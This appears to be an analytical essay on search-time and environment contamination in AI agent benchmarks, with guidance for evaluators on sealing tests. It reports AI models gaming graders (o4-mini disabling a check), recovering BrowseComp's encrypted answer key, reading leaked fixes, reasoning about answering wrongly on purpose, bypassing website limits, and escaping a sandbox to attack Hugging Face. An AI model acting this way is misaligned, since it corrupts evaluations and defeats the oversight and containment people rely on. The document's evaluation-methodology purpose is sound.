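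Benchmarks built from past events are especially exposed to answer lookup. Cybench, for example, consists of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from hacking competitions, and competitors often publish walkthroughs afterwards. CAISI found three attempts in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a challenge by finding the solution online, and one in which o3 did. In one transcript, GPT-5 downloads a walkthrough, searches it for text formatted like a flag and submits the result.

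SWE-bench Verified has the same weakness, because programmers fixed all of its bugs long ago. In two attempts, o3 read a later version of the code and saw the fix. Agents could get the later version from GitHub or by installing the latest release with the tool they use for legitimate installations. Limiting them to software downloads would therefore not have stopped them from finding the fix.

CAISI calls these cases solution contamination, a category that also includes answers left in the test environment by mistake. It treats grader gaming as a separate category. In one SWE-bench attempt, for example, a check in the code was failing when it shouldn't have, and OpenAI's o4-mini passed the tests by simply disabling it. Blocking web access would not have prevented this.

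Grader gaming was more common than answer lookup in CAISI's tests. Hamin and Edelman report that agents succeeded by using online solutions in 0.3% of Cybench transcripts and by using later versions of the code in 0.1% of SWE-bench Verified transcripts. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, where agents have to exploit known software flaws, they succeeded by gaming the grader in 4.8% of transcripts.

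These are minimum figures, and the Cybench average includes many older models that never found a solution online. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found cheating of some kind in 37.1% of passes. CAISI's percentages are of all attempts, not just passes, but this can't explain most of the difference.

CAISI's definition of solution contamination depends on what would be available in the real setting the test imitates. A programmer fixing a new bug can't read next year's version of the code, so o3's lookup clearly counts as contamination. A criminal attacking a hospital that hasn't updated its software may well find a published guide to the flaw. If the test is meant to measure that threat, reading such a guide is part of the attack, although copying a flag from one still isn't.

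### How often search agents find the answers

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) tested three of Perplexity's search agents on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), GPQA and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. It counted a question as contaminated if the agent's sources included a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. The rate was about 3.4% on HLE, 1% on SimpleQA and between 2% and 4% on GPQA, which the paper summarises as roughly 3%.

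The Hugging Face pages for HLE and GPQA had restricted access, but other users had uploaded open copies. Some of these users had removed the canary string, a marker that helps developers keep a test out of their training data. In one transcript, an agent calculated its own answer to an HLE question, found a different answer in a copy of the benchmark and submitted that instead.

The contaminated questions might have been easier than the rest. To check, Han and colleagues reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. That figure applies only to the contaminated questions, though NIST's *Background* page mentions it as if it were a drop in overall performance. If accuracy falls by 15 percentage points on 3% of the questions, the overall score falls by about half a point.

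The method for spotting contamination was crude. For HLE, it flagged any Hugging Face address containing "hle", so it would also flag a dataset about athletes, and it missed copies on every other site. Han and colleagues also tried Claude, Gemini and OpenAI agents, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their tools couldn't read the dataset previews. The 3% figure therefore applies only to one company's agents in mid-2025.

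Other websites probably contributed too. When Han and colleagues restricted search to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell but stayed well above those without search. The excluded pages may have included legitimate new sources as well as discussions of the benchmark.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked beyond Hugging Face and distinguished three levels of severity:

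- *Benchmark metadata leakage*: the search results include addresses that point to the benchmark or to sites that commonly host test questions.
- *Question-context leakage*: the agent retrieves the wording of the question, or the passage it came from, without the answer.
- *Explicit answer leakage*: the agent retrieves both the question and the answer.

The main tests used Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch agent on six medical benchmarks. The agent found explicit answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set that many exam-preparation sites have copied, but to only 1% to 8% of the questions in the other five. It usually answered correctly once it had found an explicit answer. The two milder levels didn't consistently raise accuracy and were sometimes associated with lower accuracy, possibly because the agent searched more when it was struggling.

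Wang and colleagues conclude from a set of 149 HLE questions that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%. This matches the gap between the agent's score on the whole set (24.8%) and its score on the 77 questions with no leakage of any kind (20.8%). But the agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, and excluding those three lowers its score by 1.5 points, to 23.3%. The rest of the gap comes mostly from questions where a suspicious web address merely appeared in the search results, and those questions may have been easier. Excluding questions with explicit answers lowers the score by about 2.5 points on MedMCQA and by less than half a point on each of the other four benchmarks.

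A model can find leaked answers to many questions and still score only slightly higher. On the first 100 questions of MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so at most a couple of its correct answers could have depended on the leaks. The same rate of leaks could inflate the score far more on a test the model would otherwise fail.

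### An agent that went looking for the test

The agents in these studies mostly came across the benchmark while searching for something else. In early 2026, however, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 identified the benchmark it was taking, BrowseComp, and searched for the answers. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions that require long web searches, and its answers are online but encrypted.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* describes two runs in which the model identified the benchmark and recovered the answer. In one, it processed about 30 million tokens in twelve languages and ran hundreds of failed searches before it flagged the question as a possible test item because the wording was oddly specific. It went through known benchmarks until it identified BrowseComp, then used public material to recover the answer key. It checked the recovered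 answer with an ordinary search in one of the two runs and submitted it directly in the other.

The model tried the same strategy on 16 more questions and failed for technical reasons. In four cases it searched for the benchmark instead of the answer and never gave a usable answer. The strategy can therefore lower a score as well as raise it.

Anthropic doesn't consider this a security problem, because it hadn't restricted how the model could search. But whether the model broke a rule doesn't affect the validity of the score. BrowseComp is meant to test whether an agent can find obscure facts, and the model got these two answers from the answer key.

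Anthropic then improved its method for detecting such cases and corrected its published scores. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 gives the changes for that model, and Anthropic reported similar changes for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the multi-agent set-up, one agent divides the work among several others.

| Model and set-up | Original score | Solutions newly flagged | What Anthropic did | Corrected score |
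|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, single agent | 83.97% | 3 | Marked them wrong | 83.73% |
| Opus 4.6, multi-agent | 86.81% | 11 | Blocked the leaks and reran them; 8 were still right | 86.57% |
| Sonnet 4.6, single agent | 74.72% | 9 | Marked them wrong | 74.01% |
| Sonnet 4.6, multi-agent | 82.62% | 11 | Blocked the leaks and reran them; 5 were still right | 82.07% |

The Decoder gives rates of 0.87% for several agents and 0.24% for one, and links them to the 18 runs that tried to find the answer key. The rates actually match the 11 and 3 flagged solutions out of 1,266. They are weak evidence that teams of agents, which do more searching, are much more likely to find leaked answers, because the counts for Opus 4.6 are small and the difference for Sonnet 4.6 was only 11 to 9.

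The corrections are small and depend on how Anthropic treated the flagged answers. If it had marked all 11 flagged multi-agent answers from Opus 4.6 wrong, as it did with the single agent's, the multi-agent score would have been 85.94%, and its lead over the single agent would have been 2.2 points instead of 2.8.

Anthropic also found that agents had left traces of their searches on public websites. Some commercial sites automatically create a permanent page for each search query, so an agent that searches such a site for part of a BrowseComp question may leave a page for later agents to find. One agent correctly concluded from these pages that other AI agents had searched for the same puzzle. The pages may not contain answers, but they can show how earlier agents broke the question down or what they guessed. A model can also infer from them that it is being tested. Nobody has measured how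 much this affects scores, but each new run of the benchmark can add more pages.

### When a search test measures memory

An agent can also do well on a search test because it already knows the answers. In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), Fan and colleagues looked at how much BrowseComp performance comes from memory. They took away all tools and gave each model four attempts at each question. MiniMax M2.5 got 44.5% of the questions right at least once, and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 20.4%.

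With tools, MiniMax gained another 28.5 points and DeepSeek another 49.4. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* therefore exaggerates in saying that the agents mostly use the web to confirm answers they already had. That may be true of many of MiniMax's correct answers, but DeepSeek earned more than two thirds of its total only with tools.

In another experiment, Fan and colleagues used BrowseComp-Plus, a version of the benchmark with a fixed library of documents in place of the live web. They removed every document that supported the right answer but left the search tool working. All six models did worse than they had without tools, even though they could still have answered from memory. Their average score fell from 26.1% to 6.2%, and MiniMax's fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

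Fan and colleagues infer that the agents use search mainly to confirm their guesses, and go wrong when they find no confirmation. The agents' transcripts give this some support. More than half of the queries were based on ideas that first appeared in the model's reasoning, and when the agents found supporting evidence, they used it less than a third of the time. But human researchers also start from guesses. The altered library consisted entirely of irrelevant and misleading documents, so the experiment partly measures how easily such documents mislead an agent. An agent would also lose marks for refusing to give an answer it can't confirm, although many users would prefer that it refuse.

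The experiment still shows that a model can score lower with a search tool than without one, because bad search results can make it abandon an answer it would otherwise have got right.

Fan and colleagues' new benchmark, also called LiveBrowseComp, has 335 human-written questions that each depend on at least one obscure fact from the previous 90 days. Reviewers rejected a question if older pages could replace all the recent ones, or if any of three testers solved it within 30 minutes. Every model scored below 2% without tools. With tools, the eleven models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The paper reports a typical drop of 25 to 40 points, but the drops in its table range from 14 to 36.

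The new questions could simply be harder. To check, Fan and colleagues asked people who hadn't written any of the questions to try both benchmarks with web search. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, in similar amounts of time. This is good evidence that the benchmarks are about equally hard for people, but weaker evidence that they are equally hard for agents, whose search tools may be worse than an ordinary browser at finding very recent pages.

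The models' ranking also changed. Among the open-weight models, DeepSeek v3.2 rose from last place on BrowseComp to second on LiveBrowseComp, while GLM 5.1 fell from first to third. Fan and colleagues attribute this to differences in how much the models relied on memory. That is plausible, but with only eleven models it is hard to tell how much of the change is due to chance.

Reliance on memory matters most when an agent must investigate something new, such as a software flaw disclosed last week. A high BrowseComp score is poor evidence that it can do this. LiveBrowseComp is better evidence for now, but it will become weaker evidence as developers train new models on more recent text.

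Replacing the questions regularly would solve this, but human writers are expensive. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) therefore uses three AI agents to write 800 questions from recent web pages and to replace old ones. Models score below 50% on it with web tools and below 11% without them. The 11% limit is higher than the 2% for the human-written questions, so the automated method may produce more questions that a model can answer from memory or by guessing.

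### Blocklists and repeat runs

Most evaluators who allow web access try to block pages that contain the answers. Anthropic's blocklist for HLE, published in the Opus 4.6 system card, has fewer than 30 patterns and blocks any web address that contains one of them. The patterns cover dataset hosts, homework-help sites, several individual papers and a few blog and forum posts. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 still includes a blocklist for HLE.

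A blocklist only stops leaks that someone has anticipated or found. If a paper quotes an HLE question, blocking the paper's usual address leaves copies at other addresses accessible. Wider blocks also remove useful material. Blocking all of Hugging Face probably matters little for a chemistry question, but it could hinder an agent that needs an AI model's documentation.

Restricting the agent to a specialist search engine doesn't necessarily work either. Wang and colleagues found no leaked answers on the first 100 MedQA questions for Valyu, an agent that seems to rely on curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical papers. But the leak rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from papers in that database.

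An evaluator can instead block everything except an approved list of sites. CAISI now does this for cybersecurity tests, where agents can also install software packages, and it runs coding tests fully offline. An approved list protects against copies on unknown websites, but the agent can't use any helpful page that nobody thought to approve.

Disabling an agent's web search may not remove all its access to the web. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) describes tests in which the experimenters disabled the built-in search but overlooked another tool that could also search the web. The agent tried to use that tool in 15 of 8,424 runs. Rerunning all the tests would have cost too much, so the experimenters discarded the five blocks of runs in which this happened, whether or not the attempts had succeeded.

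Because any of these controls can fail, evaluators also need to read the transcripts. For HLE, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 check every transcript for signs that the agent had found the answers online, and people reviewed the ones it flagged. An improved version of the check later found three more cases, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) also uses another AI agent to audit all 60 runs for access to the test's answers, because its blocklist may be incomplete.

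The BrowseComp reruns show why evaluators shouldn't count flagged passes as all correct or all wrong. With the leaks blocked, Opus 4.6 still got 8 of its 11 flagged questions right, and Sonnet 4.6 got 5 of 11.

In a repeat run, the agent may find another leak, and one attempt is weak evidence of how reliably it can solve a question. Evaluators also tend to rerun only the flagged passes, so if an agent wastes its time looking for an answer key and then fails, the failure stays in the score, even though the agent might have succeeded by searching normally. It would be fairer to rerun every task on which the agent looked for the benchmark, whether it passed or failed.

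### Why a small average effect can matter

Search-time contamination seems to have raised most of the scores in these studies by less than three points. That matters little to someone choosing between a model that scores 50% and one that scores 80%, but it does matter on a leaderboard where the best models are close together. Han and colleagues point out that only 2.2 points separated OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on HLE.

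Copied answers matter more as scores approach 100%. By June 2026, R&D World (2026) listed a BrowseComp score of 93.3% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in a multi-agent set-up. That leaves about 85 of the 1,266 questions unsolved. Eleven copied answers would be less than 1% of the benchmark, but equal to 13% of the number of unsolved questions.

An agent may also look for a shortcut mainly when it is stuck, as Opus 4.6 did. How often it does so across the whole benchmark can then be much lower than how often it does so on hard questions, because the average includes many easy questions where it never needed a shortcut.

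A developer's decisions may depend on those hard tasks. Suppose a developer will add safeguards if a model can complete any of the five hardest tasks in a 100-task hacking test. The model fails four of them and passes the fifth by copying a walkthrough. The copied pass raises the overall score by only one point, but it leads the developer to add safeguards because of an ability the model may not have. An evaluator could also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real but surprising pass as another case of cheating.

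Because so few tasks are decisive, an evaluator can have an expert read every transcript and can repeat each task several times with the known solutions blocked. If the model still passes, its copying the answer the first time no longer matters much.

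## Tests without web access

An evaluator can stop an agent from looking up answers online by running the test with no internet connection. Unlike a blocklist, this works even if the evaluator doesn't know which websites have the answers. But the agent also loses access to online manuals and software that people use for the same work, and the answer may already be on the test machine.

### How evaluators seal a test

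The agent usually works in a container, a software environment with its own files and settings. The evaluator installs everything the task requires and then blocks the container's network connections. The connection to the model normally has to stay open, because most commercial models run on their developers' servers and the harness contacts the model at every step. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) blocked all other connections while agents worked on 350 real issues from open-source software projects. When an agent stopped, a separate program collected its changes to the code and tested them.

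That remaining connection may still let the model search the web. Some developers offer web search as part of the model service, and those searches run on the developer's servers, where the container's network settings have no effect. The evaluator has to switch off this feature separately.

Blocking web access can prevent a lot of copying. *DoGBench* (2026) tests whether agents can update a project's documentation, for example after a code change. Its tasks come from public pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project. In an earlier version of the benchmark, agents retrieved the original pull request in 31% of runs, even though the builders had masked its identity. *DoGBench* now blocks internet access, although its builders acknowledge that the web can help documentation agents in ordinary use.

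Evaluators also have a reason to seal tests because models with web access can take unwanted actions on real websites. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Claude submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions during tests and internal use. Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

Removing web access doesn't stop a model from using memorised answers. In *Exploration Structure in LLM Agents for Multi-File Change Localization* (2026), agents had to work out which files needed changing to resolve an issue. Lines from the real fix appeared 43 times in the logs, 41 of them in text the model had written itself. Some of the lines may have been the obvious way to write the fix, but the logs are not enough to rule out memorisation.

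### Answers left in the environment

Most software projects record their history with Git, a program that stores each saved set of changes as a commit. The builder of a SWE-bench task copies a project and sets its files back to the commit before the fix. The copy may still contain later commits, including the fix. If it does, an agent can display the official solution with an ordinary Git command and no internet connection.

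In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) measured how access to later commits affects results on SWE-bench Pro. They ran models on its 731 public tasks with the internet disabled, both in the published containers, which include those commits, and in cleaned containers without them. The project files and earlier history were the same in both.

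| Model | Published containers | Cleaned containers | Difference | Tasks passed after displaying the official fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.5% | 50.6% | −6.9 points | 4.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.7% | 50.0% | −3.7 | 4.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 56.6% | −3.3 | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 58.6% | 57.5% | −1.1 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% | 54.5% | +0.5 | 0.2% |

Of the 13 commercial models compared, only the top three in the table had scores that changed by more than about a point, and smaller changes could easily be chance. Because the effect was uneven, it changed the ranking. Opus 4.6 ranked third in the published containers and eighth in the cleaned ones, where it scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.5.

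Counting the tasks on which a model displayed the official fix doesn't show how much its score was inflated. GPT-5.4 displayed the fix and passed on 5.3% of the tasks, but its score fell only 3.3 points when the fixes were removed, so it could probably have solved some of those tasks anyway. Opus 4.6 lost more points than expected from its count. The count covers only one command, and an agent can find the same fix in other ways, such as by listing recent changes to a file.

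The score of Qwen3-Coder Next, an open-weight model, fell far more, by about 14 points (from 57.75% to 43.39%), although the paper's introduction puts the inflation at no more than 6.9%. Gupta and colleagues also tried telling models to read the project's history before editing. Qwen3.6 27B scored 66.81% with this instruction in the published containers, compared with 49.68% without the instruction in the cleaned containers. Some of that 17-point difference may be legitimate, because older commits can help a programmer understand a bug. Giving the same instruction in the cleaned containers would have shown how much.

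Leaked history may also help explain how the best model on SWE-bench Pro passed so many of the tasks that OpenAI considered broken. Some of those tasks have hidden tests that require details missing from the task description, and an agent that reads the official fix can copy those details. This explanation would apply only if the developer ran the benchmark in containers that still had the later commits.

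Zheng and colleagues found the same flaw in SWE-bench Multilingual. The program that built its containers removed later commits from Python projects, but for projects in other languages it removed only the link to the online copy and left the full history on the machine. Agents could search this history for pull request numbers mentioned in the task descriptions. After a clean-up, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 8 points lower, Kimi 2.6 5 points lower and Qwen 3.6-flash 2 points lower. Each of the eight models ran the 300 tasks only once under each condition, so a 2-point drop, or six tasks, could be chance. However, none of the eight scores rose, so it is unlikely that all the drops were chance.

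Deciding how much of the history to remove is harder. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent repairing bluemonday, a package that strips dangerous code out of web pages. The task description hinted that an old problem had come back. The agent searched the project's history for the issue number and read the commit it found. Because an even older commit may contain the answer to a bug of this kind, the paper's standard set-up deletes the whole history and leaves a single commit.

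That goes further than the test's validity requires. A programmer repairing a real bug can read last year's fix, and checking earlier fixes is good practice. CAISI defines contamination by what would be available in the real setting, so the older commits are not contamination. Removing them may make the score too low.

*Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) is even stricter with agents whose configuration can't fully block the relevant Git commands. It changes a pass to a fail if the log shows that the agent used either of two commands for reading history, whatever the agent found. Gupta and colleagues' method, which removes only the later commits, is better for measuring what an agent can do, because it leaves the agent everything a programmer would have had at the time.

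*Time-Consistent Evaluation of Hierarchical Code Graphs for SWE Agents* (2026) fixes a cutoff date, takes the last version of each project before that date, and blocks access to logs and later versions. It reports no leaks in 200 tasks on each of two projects, one of them the web library React. The paper calls its method "zero-leakage", but the checks cover only what the agent can read during the test, so a model trained on later versions of React may still remember the changes.

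Answers can be left in other places too. CAISI discovered that agents had found the solution string for one Cybench challenge in a configuration file. In 6% of runs on the earlier version of *DoGBench*, agents copied from other agents' earlier attempts, because they shared a machine. The builders now start every run in a fresh container. Repairs like these take little work and don't remove anything the agent legitimately needs.

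### What else the agent loses

Cutting off the internet takes away things the agent needs. Some issue descriptions in coding benchmarks link to web pages or images that an offline agent can't open. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* acknowledges this but blocks web access anyway, on the grounds that leaked solutions are the greater danger. Gupta and colleagues allowed internet access for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, because almost all of its tasks involve downloading software.

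Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 hacking challenges with web access and 35 without it. The 25-point gap could come from copying walkthroughs found online, from lacking software and documentation in the sealed test, or from both. The two scores alone are not enough to determine how much each contributed.

The difference between the two scores can also understate how many tasks the model passed only online. Misleading search results can make a model abandon a correct answer, so it may fail some tasks online that it passes without web access. If there are five such tasks, the model passed 30 tasks in both tests and another 30 only online. The evaluator must then explain 30 tasks, although the scores differ by only 25.

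Transcripts narrow this down somewhat. Suppose the model passed 60 tasks with web access and opened a walkthrough on 20 of them. If it also passed 12 of those 20 without web access, it probably didn't need the walkthrough for those 12. The walkthrough may have made the difference on the other 8, but for some of them the model may also have installed a program that would have been enough by itself.

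The evaluator can learn more from extra runs. One option is to keep the internet off and supply the software and documentation that the agents used online, without the walkthroughs. Another is to supply only the walkthroughs. The results might look like this:

| | Without walkthroughs | With walkthroughs |
|---|---|---|
| Without extra software and documentation | 35% | 40% |
| With extra software and documentation | 50% | 60% |

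In this example, walkthroughs add 5 points if the model lacks the extra software and documentation and 10 points if it has them, because some walkthroughs rely on a program the model has to install. Software and documentation add 15 points without walkthroughs and 20 with them. How much of the gap each accounts for therefore depends on which the evaluator adds first, and neither order is more correct.

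The extra runs are still worth doing because the 50% score estimates how well the model does with normal tools on a challenge that has no published solution. The estimate may be too low if the evaluator left out a helpful manual. The evaluator should also repeat each run several times, since chance can easily move a score by a few points on 100 tasks.

The results from the cleaned SWE-bench containers are much easier to interpret because the two conditions differed only in whether the containers included the later commits. Any drop in score larger than chance would explain must therefore have come from removing them.

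### Partial access

An evaluator can also restore part of the normal working environment that sealing removes, but each method of doing so also restores some ways to look up the answer.

| Design | Example | What the agent can use | How it can still find an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed | Coding tests by Zheng and colleagues | Files and software already in the container | Files or later commits left there by mistake |
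| Software installation and approved sites | Cybersecurity tests by CAISI | New software and selected websites | A later version of the software, or a solution on an approved site |
| Fixed library of pages | BrowseComp-Plus | Whatever the evaluator put in the library | A page that the evaluator should have left out |
| Live internet | Terminal-Bench 2, as run by Gupta and colleagues | Almost anything online | Almost anything online |

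An approved list works best when documentation and solutions are on different websites. Evaluators can set such a list in Inspect, a program for running AI tests, by naming the domains that agents may contact. But a site like GitHub hosts both manuals and walkthroughs under the same domain, so evaluators can't allow the manuals without also allowing the walkthroughs. Approving individual pages would be more precise, but evaluators would have to predict which pages an agent will need.

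In tests based on old bugs, an agent that can install software may be able to install a later release and read the fix. An evaluator could prevent this with a private copy of the package repository that offers only versions released before the fix. Building one for every task takes work, because each copy has to include all the other packages the project depends on. The restriction is small for a bug from last month, but for one from 2015 the agent may lose modern tools that it would normally use.

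A frozen copy of the web lets an agent search for information without reaching live sites. Every model sees the same pages, so the evaluator can compare models tested a year apart. Agents tested on BrowseComp left traces of their searches that later agents could find, which can't happen with a frozen copy. The evaluator can also search the whole copy for answers before the test starts.

But the choice of pages has a large effect on the score, as Fan and colleagues' experiment with BrowseComp-Plus showed. Searching a small library is unrealistically easy if most of its pages are relevant, and unrealistically hard if the evaluator has left out pages that people would normally use. A very large library is more realistic, but checking it for answers becomes as difficult as cleaning training data. A frozen copy also gets out of date, and an agent can't use it to complete a task on a working website.

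According to *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026), OpenAI now uses this approach to train its most advanced models, which interact with a stored version of the web.

Live access may also lower scores by making agents wait for downloads. Gupta and colleagues found that running several Terminal-Bench 2 tasks on one machine slowed downloads, which left the agents less time to work. Removing the benchmark's time and memory limits raised scores by about 5 to 10 points, mostly on a handful of tasks that kept running out of time. A container with the software already installed avoids the download problem.

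### Checking that the test is sealed

The label "no internet access" describes how the evaluator configured a test, and the configuration may be incomplete. In *Exploration Structure in LLM Agents for Multi-File Change Localization*, one agent's built-in controls blocked network access but let it read files outside the task folder. Some other set-ups left a shared temporary folder open. An audit of all 2,205 runs found 44 in which agents had searched that folder, usually because they had guessed that the project was stored there. Doing so required no special skill or intention to cheat. The experimenters repeated those 44 runs under stricter controls.

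A highly capable agent may also get past controls that would hold a weaker one. In July 2026, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. OpenAI learned of the breach a week later, as Forlini reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

Evaluators should therefore check isolation rather than assume it. They can try to reach the internet from inside the container before the test, and record the container's connections from outside while the agent works. Angulo and colleagues warn that the agent's transcript is not enough, because a transcript from a system that has escaped is not reliable evidence of whether the isolation held. Outside testers can also help. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the evaluation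 groups METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system in October 2026.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that the company's frontier training now runs without live internet access. The policy covers training, so readers can't tell from it what access a model had when it earned a particular benchmark score. Checks are still needed, because a rule against internet access is only effective if the barrier enforcing it works.

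### When the setting looks like a test

Even a perfectly sealed environment can affect the score if the model recognises it as artificial. A container with no network is unusual because real company servers are normally connected to one, and a project with a single commit is unusual because real software projects usually have years of history. The instructions can reveal the test more directly. CAISI used to warn models on CVE-Bench that looking up exploits would make them "fail the interview".

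Recognising a test affects a model's score only if the model then behaves differently. The score understates the model's ability if it deliberately answers wrongly, as o3 once reasoned that it should, and overstates it if the model recovers the answer key, as Claude Opus 4.6 did.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters less for tests of capability than for tests of how it chooses to behave. If a model reports a fraud only because it suspects a test, the result is misleading. But a model that breaks into a practice server by the intended method has shown that it can, even if it suspects the server is artificial. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have been unable to do the task or may have chosen not to try.

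Evaluation awareness mainly weakens claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A sealed test already tends to lower scores by removing useful tools. If the model also holds back because it recognises the test, its score falls further, and the evaluator could mistake a capable model for a safe one.

Giving the model internet access doesn't necessarily stop it from recognising a test. Opus 4.6 had live web access when the wording of a question led it to suspect it was being tested. If an evaluator connects a container to the web but keeps an obviously artificial task, the model can look up answers again and can still recognise the test almost as easily.

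Counting how often a model's reasoning mentions that it is probably being tested doesn't show how much suspecting a test changes its score. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it without behaving differently. Comparing pass rates between transcripts with and without such remarks can also mislead. Suppose a model passes 50% of the tasks on which it mentions a test and 30% of the others. Suspecting a test may have improved its performance, or the easier tasks may have looked more like textbook exercises and so prompted more of these remarks.

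A better experiment changes how much the setting looks like a test while keeping the task the same. The evaluator could run each hacking challenge on a bare machine and again on one with ordinary files, user accounts and several years of project history, with no answers on either. If the pass rate is higher on the realistic machine, the model may have been holding back on the bare one. The extra files could also affect the pass rate by providing useful clues or wasting the agent's time, so the evaluator should read the transcripts to see whether the agent used them.

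## Matching the conditions of the test to the threat

Whether an evaluator should block web search depends on whose situation the test is meant to imitate. CAISI's definition of contamination refers to the real setting, which the threat model describes when the test is of a dangerous ability. Web access is therefore contamination if the actor in the threat model wouldn't have it, and otherwise legitimate.

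### One security fix, three tests

Suppose a web browser has a flaw that lets a malicious page read files on a visitor's computer. The browser's makers publish the corrected source code two weeks before the update reaches users. An evaluator could use this flaw to test three abilities.

If the task is to repair the browser, the agent represents a programmer who has just received the bug report. That programmer can't look up the fix because nobody has written it yet, so an agent that finds it online has copied the answer, as o3 did in CAISI's SWE-bench tests.

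An agent that has to attack a browser that hasn't received the update stands in for a criminal, who can read the published fix and see which part of the code was faulty. The agent may look up the same page as the agent that was supposed to repair the browser, but here a criminal would do the same. Blocking the page would make the attack look harder than it is.

If the agent has to discover the flaw, it represents an attacker working before that Monday, when nothing about the flaw was public. Reading the fix would invalidate this test too, but the agent should still have the manuals and accounts of older flaws that any attacker could consult.

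The timing of the imagined attack also matters. On the day a fix comes out, attackers have only the fix to work from. A month later, someone may have published a working exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. In CVE-Bench, the test of known flaws, CAISI now lets agents download the vulnerable software's source code but not look up exploit code or detailed analyses. These rules suit a threat model in which the attacker acts before anyone has published an analysis. They are too strict for an attack on a hospital that is a year behind on its updates, because finished exploits may be easy to find by then.

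Letting the agent use the finished exploit makes the hospital test realistic but not very informative, since the attacker could have downloaded it without AI. A more useful test would give the agent the exploit at the start and cover whatever the attacker would still have to do, such as adapting it to the hospital's systems.

Before seeing any results, evaluators should also write down what resources they assume the actor has. NIST's background page defines unintended solutions by the evaluator's intent, not the model's, which is the right standard for validity. But an evaluator who never stated that intent can decide afterwards that an embarrassing answer lookup was realistic or that an alarming pass was cheating.

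### Exploits built from published fixes

Security researchers call a flaw a zero-day while the software's maker doesn't know about it, and an N-day once it is public. N-days are still useful to attackers because many machines go without the fix for days or months, a delay called the patch gap.

*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Anthropic's models could turn published fixes into attacks. It used 18 fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs in web pages, and 21 for the core of Windows.

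The models received roughly what an attacker would have when the fix came out. For Firefox, this was the code change, the name of the affected component, a severity rating, and copies of the engine from before and after the fix. Microsoft doesn't publish Windows source code, so the models worked from the old and new program files and Microsoft's short public notice about each flaw.

Several controls kept the models from copying someone else's exploit. The models had no internet connection. For Firefox, the team withheld the programmers' test of the fix and the demonstration supplied by whoever reported the flaw, since either could have shown how to trigger the flaw. The Windows flaws all dated from after the models' training cutoffs. Xiao and colleagues don't say this about the Firefox flaws, but most of those fixes come from around the same time, so the models probably hadn't seen them either.

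To pass the Firefox test, an exploit had to read a random secret from a file that web programs can't normally reach. It also had to work on the old version and fail on the fixed one, which showed that it used the intended flaw. For Windows, the grader reran each exploit on a fresh machine, and a language model checked the transcript and the code for cheating.

Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, triggered 14 of the 18 Firefox flaws and built working exploits for eight. Claude Opus 4.8 triggered 11 and exploited two. On Windows, Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the 21 flaws and used eight of them to take full control of the machine. No other model took full control, though three triggered between 13 and 15 flaws.

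Triggering the 18 Windows flaws cost about $2,200 in total, and the eight full exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. The quickest Firefox exploit took just under an hour, and the fix for that flaw didn't reach users for another 18 days. Each reported time is for the fastest of three attempts, so someone who tried once would often wait longer or fail.

These conditions were harder than a real attacker's in one way, because the models couldn't consult manuals or articles about similar flaws. They were easier in two others. The Firefox tests used the JavaScript engine alone, without a full browser's other protections, and the team had picked out the security fixes in advance. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes those fixes among its ordinary improvements with no details of the flaw, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), so a real attacker first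 has to recognise them.

The biggest mismatch was the model. A test should match the actor's access to AI as well as to the web, which is also why a filtered model is usually the wrong one to test. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, and Xiao and colleagues tested the company's public models with the safeguards turned off. An ordinary criminal in June 2026 had neither Mythos Preview nor the public models without safeguards. The results were good evidence of what criminals could do once they had a model like Mythos Preview, but not that they could already do it.

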